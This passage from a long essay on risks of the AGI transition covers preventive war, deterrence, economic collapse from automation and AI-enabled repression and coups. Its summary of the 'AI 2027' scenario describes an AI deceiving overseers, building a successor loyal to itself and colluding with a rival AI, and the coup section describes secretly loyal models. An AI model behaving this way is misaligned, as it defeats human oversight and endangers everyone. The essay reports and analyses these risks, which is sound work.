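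Low odds of war are compatible with Delaney's much higher figure for sabotage, because that figure covers cyberattacks and secret damage to data centres, which states can carry out without going to war. A full preventive war would be far rarer and far deadlier.

### Why nuclear weapons might still deter

The first row of the table assumes that AGI could give one country a decisive military lead. James Fearon, whose 1995 paper set out the bargaining model, doubts this in his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025). He argues that a country could use AGI to defeat a rival with a secure nuclear force only if AGI made possible either a first strike that destroyed nearly all of the rival's nuclear weapons or a nearly perfect defence against them.

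A country launching a nuclear first strike would have to find submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at the same time, and thousands of pieces of equipment would have to work as intended. The attacker could never rehearse the strike, so even a brilliant AI could not reliably estimate its chance of success. The defender could add decoys and choose its moves at random. Missile defence faces similar problems, and a country that lost confidence in its missiles could look for other ways to deliver its warheads.

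Economic growth would not make it safe to attack a nuclear-armed state. North Korea has 7 percent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion extremely dangerous. Fearon compares conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war, rather than to a wrestling match that the stronger side wins. If he is right, falling behind in AI is much less threatening to China or the United States than MAIM assumes, and a preventive attack makes little sense.

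His argument is less reassuring for countries without nuclear weapons. It also allows for a dangerous period in which AGI weakens existing nuclear forces and the states that own them hurry to rebuild them. Even then, he thinks a planned first strike is unlikely, and he worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to attack.

Leaders would also have to believe him. The central point of Mueller's chapter in the same collection is that stability depends on what decision-makers expect AI to do, even if they are wrong. A RAND crisis exercise offers a little evidence for this. In the "Two Moonshots" scenario, participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever had it first wanted a more aggressive response, and RAND found that carrying it out would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. The participants were role-players, but real officials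 could disagree in the same way and have just as little time.

Two other contributors disagree about whether a slower race would help. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is, so a quick and open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed makes companies and governments cut corners on safety and security. Kreps's argument depends on the race being open, but competitors usually become more secretive as the stakes rise.

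### Protection, retaliation and reassurance

Mueller describes three ways a government can discourage an attack on its AI projects: threatening to retaliate, giving the rival reasons to prefer peace, and protecting the projects so that an attack would probably fail. He points out that the three interfere with each other.

Protection means hiding, hardening and duplicating data centres. This is expensive, and a rival can always look for the part left unprotected. Retaliation costs less in advance, since the United States and China already have powerful armed forces, but it works badly against secret sabotage because a government doesn't know whom to punish if it can't prove who damaged a training run. Reassurance might include sharing technology or deliberately leaving projects open to attack, as Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest. Mueller thinks a government cannot make its projects as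 safe as possible while also leaving them vulnerable enough to reassure its rivals.

Where data centres are built affects how many people would die if deterrence failed. Putting them near towns could make a threat to retaliate more believable, because an attack would kill civilians. Delaney notes that someone who favours MAIM should want them in remote places, so that sabotage kills fewer people and is less likely to escalate. Remote sites are clearly better for reducing transition risk.

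Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue mainly for protection in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, published in April. They recommend that the American government make the country's AI industry resilient enough to survive an attack and develop ways to counter the new military abilities that AI gives rivals. Their strategy aims to avoid disaster however the AI race goes and to keep as many options open as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

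"Rideout" is appealing because it requires no treaty and no agreement about when AGI will arrive, and it is also useful against hackers and terrorists. But a rival may be unable to tell whether a country is burying its data centres to survive an attack or to race undisturbed, which is why Hendrycks and Khoja warn against hardening. Resilience also doesn't help if the AI inside the data centre is misaligned, since the same protection would make it harder for anyone else to shut it down.

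Mazarr's plan combines resilience with reassurance. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each kept up in AI and improved its intelligence about the other. He expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and through many small steps, so no single moment would force either country to choose between attack and defeat. If he is wrong, the promise would be harder to keep when it was needed.

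### "AI 2027"

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that combines many of these pressures. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, leads the AI race. China responds by merging its AI companies' research and concentrating its computing in a secure zone beside a nuclear power station. In the United States, AI takes some office jobs, and ten thousand people protest in Washington.

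In the scenario AI 2027, Chinese spies steal OpenBrain's best model in February 2027. The American president orders cyberattacks in return, but they do little damage because China has isolated its new site from outside networks. Both countries move forces around Taiwan. By August, American officials are planning for possible strikes on Chinese data centres, and some in Beijing want action against Taiwan, the source of most American AI chips. Diplomats are also discussing possible terms for an AI arms control treaty.

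So the leading country is the one that attacks first and plans more attacks, as Burdette and Demelash's finding about monopolies would suggest. The failed cyberattacks also illustrate a danger in MAIM's series of escalating measures, because a government whose milder measures fail has to either give up or escalate.

The endings diverge in October 2027, after someone leaks evidence that OpenBrain's newest system, Agent-4, is misaligned. The public is furious, and a committee of company executives and government officials has to decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

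In the "race" ending they continue, because China is only months behind. Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4 rather than to people. The successor wins the government's trust, and both countries build robot armies. The American and Chinese AI systems then negotiate a peace treaty, which is really a deal between the systems themselves. In 2030 the systems kill almost everyone with biological weapons.

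In the "slowdown" ending, the committee restricts Agent-4, catches it deceiving its overseers and shuts it down. The United States pools its companies' computing power and builds systems whose reasoning people can read. These systems become superintelligent but stay under control. They reach an agreement with China's misaligned AI, which betrays its government. China's rulers later fall in a bloodless coup. Humanity survives, although a very small group of Americans has had enormous power over its future.

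Neither ending includes a major war between the two countries. In the first, nearly all the deaths occur in a single catastrophe, years after tensions peak. The writers chose this outcome, and it depends on AI systems being good enough at diplomacy to prevent a war that people were preparing to fight. If the American officials had carried out their plans in August 2027, the story could have become one about transition risk.

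### The American and Chinese talks of 2026

Real diplomacy began earlier than in the scenario. After a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios.

If escaped AI agents broke into a Chinese power company, Beijing might suspect an American attack, and a quick warning from Washington through a channel of this kind could stop it from retaliating. The warning would have to be believable and arrive in time. OpenAI was slow to stop the tests that led to the Hugging Face intrusion, so a government could easily learn of an incident from the victim.

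The two presidents discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke wrote in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China said in its account of the talks that AI should always remain under human control. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further, saying the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included such an agreement.

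A shared rule about military decisions would make an accidental war less likely, particularly one in which automated forces respond to each other faster than leaders can intervene. It would not remove the motive for a deliberate attack, because leaders could still decide to bomb a data centre. To remove that motive, each government would need some way to see how far the other's AI project had progressed, and some reason to think it could tolerate the result. Mazarr found little sign that either government yet saw itself as close to a decisive defeat. That makes this a good time to negotiate inspections, although governments that don't feel threatened may also see little reason to accept them.

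## 2025 and 2026: How the loss of human work could become an economic collapse

Unlike a war, an economic collapse can happen without anyone deciding to start it. If AI systems do most jobs better and more cheaply than people, every company has a reason to replace its staff, and the people it lays off have less to spend at other companies. Total output could then fall, as it did in the 1930s, or it could keep growing while most people became poor. Either outcome would be a serious harm in itself and could set off the conflicts described in earlier sections.

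### Why companies serve people now

Kulveit and colleagues begin the economic part of *Gradual Disempowerment* by describing how much today's economy depends on people. In the United States, consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of output, and for over a century about 60 percent of output has gone to paying for labour. People can buy coffee because farmers, drivers and baristas want to earn money and because most customers have useful work that lets them pay, but no law of economics guarantees that anyone can get coffee or food.

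Earlier machines, such as the threshing machine, took over narrow tasks, and most displaced workers eventually found other jobs. AI could compete for those other jobs too. A company that made people approve every decision would be slower than its rivals. Companies can copy a trained AI system, while a human expert needs years of education. Employers also pay payroll taxes and follow safety rules for people but not for software. If students expect AI to take over a profession, fewer will train for it, so people may become less competitive even before AI can do the work.

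In the milder outcome that Kulveit and colleagues describe, people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. In the worse one, they can't afford basic goods despite a booming economy, because they must bid against AI companies for land, energy and raw materials. A family on a fixed income could get AI-made entertainment for almost nothing but struggle to heat its home if data centres bid up the price of electricity.

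Companies can use their money to change the laws and public opinion that normally restrain them, as the tobacco industry did for decades. AI companies could spend their profits on lobbying for looser rules, which would let them replace more workers and earn higher profits. People attached to AI companions might oppose restrictions on them. Governments would hesitate to slow automation if rival states were speeding it up. They would also need their citizens less as more of their revenue came from AI.

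This cycle can be broken. Many governments eventually taxed cigarettes heavily and banned most advertising for them, and smoking declined. But this took decades, and the campaigners and voters who pushed for these measures had incomes that didn't depend on tobacco companies.

### When lost wages become lost sales

An example shows how replacing workers could cause a slump. Suppose a country's income is 100. Workers receive 60 in wages and spend 95 percent of it, while owners receive 40 in profits and spend half. Automation then moves 20 from wages to profits.

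| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 40 |
| Profits | 40 | 60 |
| Spending from wages | 57 | 38 |
| Spending from profits | 20 | 30 |
| Total consumer spending | 77 | 68 |

Consumer spending falls by 9, or about 12 percent. Companies and the government had been buying the remaining 23 of output. If they now buy 32, total output stays at 100 and there is no recession, but workers have still lost a third of their income.

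If companies and the government keep spending 23, businesses can't sell everything they make. They cut production, which lowers incomes and reduces spending further. Output settles where

output = 0.68 × output + 23

which gives about 72, a fall of 28 percent. Wages end up at about 29, less than half of what they were.

In *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, the economist Alex Imas considers a more extreme case, an island where 100 workers catch fish and pick coconuts for 10 owners. Machines take over both jobs, so the workers earn nothing. Each owner wants only 10 fish and 10 coconuts a day, so the island produces 200 items a day although its machines could produce 10,000. In a version with more realistic numbers, labour's share of income falls from 60 to 5 percent and output falls by almost half.

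Imas doubts this would happen, because rich people keep finding new things to buy, companies can invest what owners save, and governments would probably act before a slump became that deep. He expects weak demand to slow growth rather than reverse it. But he warns that growth figures are a poor guide to welfare, because many people could lose their main income while output rose.

### When wages rise and when they collapse

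*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models how automation affects wages. It divides work into many small tasks, which machines take over from easiest to hardest. At first this can raise wages, because the economy produces more and still needs people for the remaining tasks. Wages collapse when too few of those tasks are left to employ everyone. Some people then have to compete with machines for the same work, which pulls everyone's wage down to the cost of using a machine instead.

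If F is the share of tasks that machines can do, wages stay above that level only while

capital per worker > F ÷ (1 − F)

where one unit of capital does as much automated work as one worker. The simulations start with F at 61 percent, which requires about 1.6 units of capital per worker, and the economy has 4.6. If it never added more, wages would reach the machine level when F rose to 82 percent. At 95 percent, the economy would need 19 units per worker. So wages depend on a race between automation and investment. Losing it is costly, since Korinek and Suh's starting values imply that the wage would fall from about 1.4 to 0.5, a drop of nearly two-thirds.

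| Scenario | Automation | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Machines take over about 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year | Keep rising |
| Baseline AGI | Complete within 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete |
| Aggressive AGI | Complete within 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Very fast at first, then slow | Collapse early, then recover from about year 9 |

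In the two AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18 percent a year, doubling about every four years, while wages stay flat. There is no slump because the model has a single typical household that owns all the capital, does all the work, and spends or invests everything it earns. That household gets richer even as its wage collapses. In a real economy, people who owned little besides their ability to work would get poorer.

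Korinek and Suh's forecast gets worse when they add a resource in fixed supply, such as minerals. Wages then peak after about 10 years, even with business-as-usual automation. This supports Kulveit and colleagues' worry about land and energy. But automating research raises wages, so in the model wages could go either way.

The fourth scenario matters most for transition risk. In it, wages recover only after several years, during which many households might lose their savings and homes.

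### How small harms add up

A society already short of money, trust or working institutions might not last until the recovery. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts a "decisive" catastrophe, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, with an "accumulative" one. In an accumulative catastrophe, smaller harms gradually weaken a society until a further shock causes a collapse it can't recover from.

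Her example, the "perfect storm MISTER", is set in 2040. The name stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation and rights infringement. In this scenario, fake videos and personalised propaganda have made public debate almost impossible. Criminals hijack household devices and use them to attack power grids, and small laboratories use AI to design deadlier germs. People censor themselves because they assume someone is watching. Automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed before 2025, and a basic income has fallen short because companies resisted the taxes needed to fund it. The world economy has split into an American and a Chinese bloc.

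Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts the power on three continents. Financial markets crash and riots break out. After years of disinformation, people don't trust the officials who are trying to restore order. AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start making serious errors. Governments are too busy with domestic crises to help each other, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Christiano's scenario, in which many systems fail together, also begins with a crisis, but Kasirzadeh's doesn't require any AI system to seek power.

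Repeated shocks could be more dangerous than a single one. Suppose, for illustration, that a society has 100 units of reserves, such as savings, spare equipment and experienced officials. Each crisis uses up 30, the society rebuilds 20 before the next, and it can't recover if reserves fall below 45. The first crisis leaves it with 70, the second with 60 and the third with 50. The fourth is no worse than the first, but it leaves the society with 40, too few to recover. If the society rebuilt 30 each time, it could survive any number of such crises.

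*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) suggests that rebuilding might fall behind because each emergency uses up funds and pulls experts away from preventing the next one, and eventually those experts leave. The paper's simulations only illustrate this idea, so they are weak evidence of how quickly real governments would run short of money and experts.

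Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without humanity dying out or losing its future. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and points to how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. But most economies recovered within a few years, partly because countries could trade and share vaccines. The trigger in her scenario, a blackout across three continents, would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so the scenario doesn't show that accumulated damage could make a modest shock fatal. The scenario is more convincing as an account of how a transition could kill millions of people than as a route to permanent collapse.

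### A fictional crisis in 2028

*The Consequences of Abundant Intelligence*, published by the investment research firm CitriniResearch in February 2026, described an economic crisis of this kind in enough detail to alarm investors. It is a fictional memo dated June 2028, which the firm labels a scenario and not a prediction.

In the memo, companies start replacing office workers in early 2026, and profits and share prices rise sharply until October. Displaced workers take worse jobs, which pushes down pay in those jobs too. One product manager who earned $180,000 a year ends up earning $45,000 as an Uber driver. The United States is in recession by the second quarter of 2027. A year later, unemployment is 10.2 percent and shares have lost 38 percent of their value.

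The damage is large because the lost jobs were well paid, and the top tenth of earners account for more than half of consumer spending. The damage then spreads through the financial system. Software companies default on loans that life insurers hold, and lenders begin to doubt that $13 trillion of mortgages will be repaid. These mortgages were sound when banks made them, unlike many of the loans behind the 2008 crisis, but borrowers can no longer count on their salaries.

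CitriniResearch also explains why spending on AI might not make up for lost wages. In its example, a company that used to spend $100 million on staff and $5 million on AI now spends $70 million and $20 million. Its workers lose $30 million, but its AI suppliers gain only $15 million.

Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) reported that the essay may have helped cause that week's fall in the stock market. In *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, the economist Paul Krugman compared the reaction to the panic over Orson Welles's 1938 radio play about a Martian invasion.

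The trading firm Citadel Securities published a more detailed reply, *2026 global intelligence crisis* (2026), which argues that output can't rise while total demand collapses, because consumers, companies, governments or foreigners have to buy it. This is a good objection to "Ghost GDP", CitriniResearch's name for output that appears in official statistics but never reaches ordinary households as income. It is weaker against the rest of the scenario, in which output falls from 2027. Total demand could also hold up if spending by companies building data centres replaced the spending households could no longer afford.

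Citadel Securities argues that a lasting slump would require much faster adoption of AI, the replacement of nearly all labour, no government response, hardly any new investment and unlimited growth in computing. If computing were limited, heavy demand would raise its price, and people would remain cheaper for some tasks. Marginal Revolution's *More on the economics of AGI* (2026) quoted the list with approval. But a temporary slump needs much less. In the spending example, moving a fifth of national income from wages to profits was enough, as long as nobody made up for the lost spending.

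Central banks could help to offset weak demand by cutting interest rates. The economist Luca Fornaro finds that this could turn an AI slump into a boom, but that AI makes it harder to raise employment without causing inflation. Weak demand could also leave central banks unable to cut rates far enough, so he suggests subsidising employment and cutting taxes on labour as well.

### The figures for late 2026

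The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the government's revised estimate of 25 November, reported by Axios in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). That is consistent with CitriniResearch's scenario, which also has a boom in 2026. Some of the growth came from building AI infrastructure, which could stop. In a briefing on the 2025 economy, Josh Bivens of the Economic Policy Institute doubted that AI spending alone had kept the country out of recession, but considered that spending fragile.

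Productivity is better evidence against the scenario. In CitriniResearch's version of 2026, output per hour grows faster than at any time since the 1950s. Actual output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, which the US Bureau of Labor Statistics published in November 2026. That growth rate is at the low end of its range for the past two years. If AI were already replacing office workers on a huge scale without reducing output, productivity should have risen much faster. The figure could still change quickly if companies are paying for AI systems they have not yet learned to use well.

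In the third quarter of 2026, employee pay and benefits made up 49.6 percent of US gross domestic income, the total income from production in the country. *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026), in the International Business Times, reports that 2026 is on track to be the first year since records began in 1929 in which this share is below half. Kulveit and colleagues would expect a fall, but the figure doesn't show that AI caused it. The figure also leaves out what self-employed people earn, so it isn't comparable with the 60 percent from Kulveit and colleagues. Total pay can rise even as its share of income falls. If gross domestic income grew by 4 percent while the share fell from 50.5 to 49.6 percent, total pay would rise by about 2 percent.

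Call centres are among the workplaces most exposed to AI. In October 2026 the workforce data firm Revelio Labs reported, in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, that global call centre employment was 5.3 percent below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who moved on went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, which usually paid less and are also exposed to AI. But the decline has been gradual, and it isn't universal. The Philippine industry association says the country's contact centres and business process firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026).

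The figures show no sign of an American slump by the third quarter of 2026, and they make it unlikely that AI has rapidly replaced workers across the whole economy so far. They can't show what would happen if AI could do most jobs.

### Redistribution and shared ownership

In the spending example, giving workers a third of the higher profits would restore their income to 60 and consumer spending to 77. A government could tax profits and pay the money out, or it could give everyone a share in companies. Imas prefers a national fund that owns shares and pays dividends, like the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests the state's oil revenue. He would forbid people to sell their stakes, because anyone who sold could end up with neither a wage nor a dividend.

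Ownership has the advantage that dividends can rise automatically as income moves from wages to profits, while taxes on wages bring in less just when more people need help. In CitriniResearch's scenario, federal revenue is 12 percent below forecast by early 2028, while Congress argues over a tax on AI computing and a plan to give the public a claim on AI profits. A fund set up before the crisis would avoid some of that delay.

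But national funds would do little for people in other countries. In the same scenario, American companies cancel contracts with India's software industry, which exports over $200 billion of services a year, and an American fund would pay nothing to programmers in Bangalore who lost their jobs.

Kulveit and colleagues raise a deeper objection. Governments have to listen to citizens partly because they depend on citizens' taxes and work. If people live on payments from the state, and the state gets its money from AI companies, then the state has economic power over the people instead. Citizens could no longer threaten to strike or withhold taxes if the state cut their payments. They might still revolt, unless AI had also made revolts easy to suppress.

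Pensioners are a partial counterexample. Many live on state payments, yet politicians rarely cut pensions, because pensioners vote. But they live in countries that still depend on working people, most of whom hope to draw a pension one day. Legal ownership would be harder to take away than a benefit, though how secure it is depends on its legal terms. Alaska's governor cut the state's Permanent Fund dividend roughly in half in 2016, and the state's supreme court upheld the decision.

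The objection is therefore a reason to give people ownership early, with strong legal protection, rather than rely on the goodwill of a future government. Workers have the most bargaining power while companies still need them. In 2026 American employees still received about half of gross domestic income, so they could demand a share of AI profits from a much stronger position than they would have after a collapse in wages.

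## 2025 and 2026: Whether people would revolt, and whether governments with AI could suppress them

How seriously a government took the threat of revolt would depend on how much it still needed its citizens and how hard it would be to suppress them.

### Taxpayers, workers and soldiers

Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments need citizens to staff the ministries and fill the army, as well as to work and pay taxes. Citizens mostly do this willingly, which costs the state far less than constant force would. The historical sociologist Charles Tilly, whom they cite, thought this dependence had made governments more responsive. A state that needs skilled workers has a reason to build schools, and one that needs a motivated army has a reason to extend political rights. This can happen even under a dictatorship. In South Korea and Taiwan, investment in public education helped bring about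 democracy two generations later.

A "rentier state", which lives mainly on income such as oil revenue, depends less on its citizens. It collects little tax from them, so they have less of a hold over their rulers, and the rulers can use the oil money or similar income to keep the army and the wealthy loyal. Kulveit and colleagues expect a government that lived on taxes from AI companies to behave in a similar way. This isn't inevitable, since Norway earns a great deal from oil and remains a democracy. But Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and it still needs Norwegians to serve as police officers and soldiers.

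Soldiers and police may overthrow a government that badly harms the groups they come from, or stand aside while others do. Individual soldiers and police can also refuse orders. Automated surveillance and weapons would weaken both restraints on the government. AI officials would also appeal to rulers because they would not take bribes or build up their own power, as long as they stayed under control.

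Citizens might at first be pleased with the result, and could lose the ability to rebel before they wanted to. Kulveit and colleagues describe a state with less crime, less petty corruption and better public services, where elections still take place. But its politicians rely on AI systems to draft laws and even to tell them what the law is, and its security services can stop a protest before it starts.

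### Why a ruling group represses or gives way

The economists Acemoglu and Robinson, in *Economic Origins of Dictatorship and Democracy* (2006), modelled the choice rulers face when people threaten to revolt. In their model, a small, rich elite governs a majority of poorer citizens. The elite can promise the citizens money, hand over power by allowing democracy, or use force.

Suppose the elite receives a share θ of all income, and a revolution would destroy a share μ. Citizens divide 1 − θ among themselves if they don't revolt and 1 − μ if they revolt and win, so they gain by revolting when θ > μ. For example, they would gain if the elite takes half of all income and a revolution would destroy 30 percent.

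The elite could offer protesters money to stay at home, but could take it back once the crowds have gone. Democracy is a more believable offer because it lets citizens set taxes and often gives them more control over the army. It also encourages people to form parties and trade unions, which then have a reason to defend it.

Democracy costs the elite money, because the citizens vote for a tax and share the revenue equally. An elite that makes up a fraction δ of the population pays a share θ of the tax but gets back only a share δ of the revenue. At a tax rate τ, it loses τ(θ − δ) out of its income of θ. If repression would destroy a fraction κ of the elite's income then, leaving aside the economic waste that taxes cause, the elite prefers repression to democracy when

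κ < τ(1 − δ/θ)

For example, if the richest 10 percent receive half of all income and the citizens would vote for a 40 percent tax, the right side is 0.4 × (1 − 0.2), or 32 percent. The elite would use force if doing so cost less than 32 percent of its income.

In this model, democracy is most likely when inequality is moderate. Citizens in a fairly equal society have too little to gain from a revolution to threaten one, while the elite in a very unequal society has so much to lose that it would rather fight than accept democracy.

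A small concession may also make a government look weak and encourage citizens to demand more. An earlier paper by Acemoglu and Robinson, *Democratization or Repression?* (1999), shows how this can happen when citizens don't know whether their government is strong enough to defeat a revolution. Suppose the concession is worth 2 to them, a successful revolution is worth 10 and a failed one is worth -5. They revolt if they think the chance that the government is weak is above 7/15, or about 47 percent. A government that fears this may skip the compromise and choose between force and full democracy. If citizens knew how strong it was, a moderately strong government could offer the small concession and keep the peace. Secret AI weapons or surveillance could therefore make compromise harder, even if the government would have preferred it.

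### How AI could make repression cheaper

In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu sent the army against protesters. The army changed sides, leaving only the secret police loyal to him, and his government fell. Six months earlier, China's leaders had sent tanks against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, and enough of the army obeyed to crush the protests. A ruler who controlled an army of machines would face much less uncertainty about whether it would obey.

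Surveillance also makes repression easier. If the police can identify fifty organisers early and arrest them at home, they may never have to fire on a crowd. Waging Nonviolence (2022), a publication about protest movements, points out that this reduces the risk of mutiny too, because soldiers rarely have to face the people they are helping to repress.

Repression is also expensive because it disrupts production. Workers strike, skilled people emigrate and investors leave. Acemoglu and Robinson argue that landowners have been more willing to use force than factory owners, partly because factory owners depend more on workers' cooperation. The owner of a fully automated factory would be more like a landowner in this respect.

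In the example, suppose repression would cost the elite 40 percent of its income today, mostly through lost production. The elite would accept democracy, since that cost is above the 32 percent threshold. If AI took over most of the work and policing, the cost might fall to 5 percent. The elite would also have more to protect if AI raised its share of income from 50 to 90 percent. The threshold would then rise to about 36 percent at the same tax rate, and to 53 percent if the citizens now wanted a 60 percent tax.

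But AI could also make concessions cheaper. If the economy grew tenfold, giving everyone a comfortable life might cost the elite only a few percent of its income. Acemoglu and Robinson's model doesn't allow for this because it assumes citizens always want more money. Many people would probably settle for security and comfort, though others would still fight for a say in how they were governed.

An automated economy may also be easy to sabotage. A few people who cut power lines or damage cooling systems could do a lot of harm, so a government might still lose a lot by putting down a revolt, even if nobody went on strike. Whether machines refuse orders depends partly on how developers train them. Developers could train military AI to refuse an order to fire on peaceful protesters, but a government that controlled the developers could make them undo that training.

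If citizens can see that repression is becoming easier, they have less reason to trust the government's promises about the future. In the bargaining model, they are the side losing power, and their best chance to revolt may be before the government has automated its police. A government that announced a plan to do so could provoke the uprising it wanted to prevent.

### Facial recognition and unrest in China

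The best evidence on whether AI helps governments control unrest comes from China. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), Beraja, Kao and colleagues asked whether local officials there buy facial recognition after unrest, and whether it works.

They collected 9,267 incidents of unrest from news reports between 2014 and 2020, including protests, public demands and threats such as boycotts. Then they searched almost 3 million government contracts and found 28,023 between public security agencies and facial-recognition companies. In one 2018 contract, a company agreed to supply a police department in Heilongjiang province with a system covering at least 30 million people.

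Local agencies bought more facial recognition in the quarter after unrest. An increase of one standard deviation in unrest (about 18 incidents in a quarter) was followed by an increase of 0.20 standard deviations in purchases (about 0.7 contracts, compared with an average of 1.7).

This could be misleading if, for example, fast-growing cities had both more protests and more money for technology. Beraja and colleagues therefore looked at how local weather, such as thunder, rain or poor visibility, changed the amount of unrest on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. Purchases also rose after this weather-related unrest, and the estimated effect was nearly twice as large.

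They also used the weather to test whether the technology reduced unrest. In places with little police AI, there was much more unrest after weather that favoured it. An additional standard deviation of police AI weakened this effect by about a quarter, and by at least half where the police had also bought high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone did not reduce unrest, and neither did AI bought by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools. This makes it less likely that places with more police AI had less unrest simply because they were better run.

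The one-quarter figure is imprecise, with a margin of error that runs from almost nothing to about half. Police departments also chose how much AI to buy, so some unknown difference between places could explain part of the result. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI. Most of the incidents were small and local, so they don't show whether the same technology could stop a mass uprising. In November 2022 people in many Chinese cities protested against COVID-19 restrictions despite the cameras, and the government dropped most of the restrictions within weeks.

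Repression also helped the AI companies. In the two years after winning a police contract in an area with recent unrest, a company produced about 10 more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. Some were for ordinary commercial customers. Such companies also became three times as likely to start exporting. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023), a later study by the same four economists, found that autocracies and weak democracies were more likely than other countries to import this technology from China, especially in years of domestic unrest.

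### What mass protest has achieved

Facial recognition is useful to a government only if protest is a threat, and history suggests that it often is. The political scientist Erica Chenoweth and a colleague, Maria Stephan, collected data on 323 violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006. Of the nonviolent campaigns, 53 percent succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones, according to an encyclopedia entry, *Erica Chenoweth*. Chenoweth had begun studying the subject believing that only violence brought about major political change, according to Nicholasen's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*.

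A campaign's size seemed to matter most to its success. Robson (2019) reported in *The '3.5% rule'* that no nonviolent campaign had failed once 3.5 percent of the population took part. In the United States that would be about 12 million people. One organiser quoted in Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) said the figure had become "kind of a golden rule" among activists.

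Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, calls the rule a tendency, not a law. A movement in Bahrain failed between 2011 and 2014 although more than 6 percent of the population had joined it at its peak, and most successful movements never reached 3.5 percent. Large crowds may also partly reflect a government's existing weakness, because more people dare to join when they expect to win.

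Protest has become less effective since 2010. Fewer than 34 percent of nonviolent revolutions and only 8 percent of violent ones have succeeded since then, according to Peace Magazine's *Newsworthy*. Harvard's Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth directs, reports that governments have defeated about 90 percent of mass movements that demanded democracy.

*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020) attributes the decline to cleverer governments and changes in the movements. These figures don't show that AI caused it. According to Waging Nonviolence (2017), Chenoweth's possible explanations include less skilled organisers, more movements with a violent fringe, and governments that have become better at stopping their security forces from defecting. The last is the most relevant here, because if the police and army were largely automated, movements would have fewer people to win over, and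 even the lower success rates since 2010 could overstate their chances.

According to the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), online tools first strengthened nonviolent campaigns, but authoritarian governments then learned to use technology against them. Activists have responded with encrypted and disappearing messages, and the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny kept tweeting from prison. But encryption doesn't stop a government from identifying faces in a crowd, and it helps little if a group chat includes a government informer, a role an AI system could play in thousands of chats at once.

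### Coups that need fewer people

Coups also depend on cooperation. In August 1991 Soviet hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow, but an elite unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar for the research organisation Forethought, argues that AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power without such cooperation.

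"AI-Enabled Coups" (2025) identifies three dangers. A head of state could replace officers and officials with AI systems loyal only to him. Someone inside an AI company could train a model to serve them secretly while appearing neutral, and that model could pass its loyalty on to the systems it helped build. Finally, a few people might have sole access to AI far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons. All three could happen even if the AI were aligned with the person giving the orders.

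The report recommends that developers set rules against their AI systems helping with coups and let independent auditors check the systems for secret loyalties. It also recommends that no small group have sole access to the most powerful systems. These measures could also protect protesters, since a military AI that refused to storm a parliament might also refuse to attack a peaceful crowd. The first danger is the hardest to address this way, because a head of state may decide which rules the military's systems follow.

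No one has yet carried out such a coup, so the case for the danger rests on reasoning about what AI could do. That reasoning still shows that people might have to resist a human ruler during the transition, and that they might have very little time.

### Jedlička's objection to a passive society

In August 2026, Jedlička complained that accounts of a gradual transition to AI control show hardly any opposition. He argues that Kulveit and colleagues, and Kasirzadeh in her account of accumulating harms, mostly include effects that make things worse, such as companies using AI profits to lobby for more automation. They leave out most of the ways people might notice the danger and push back. He attributes this to technological determinism, the belief that technology develops by its own logic and society mainly adapts to it.

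He describes several forces that could change the course of events. The first is interpretation, since people act on what they believe about AI, even when it is false. If a company blames AI for layoffs caused by bad management, its former employees may still turn against AI.

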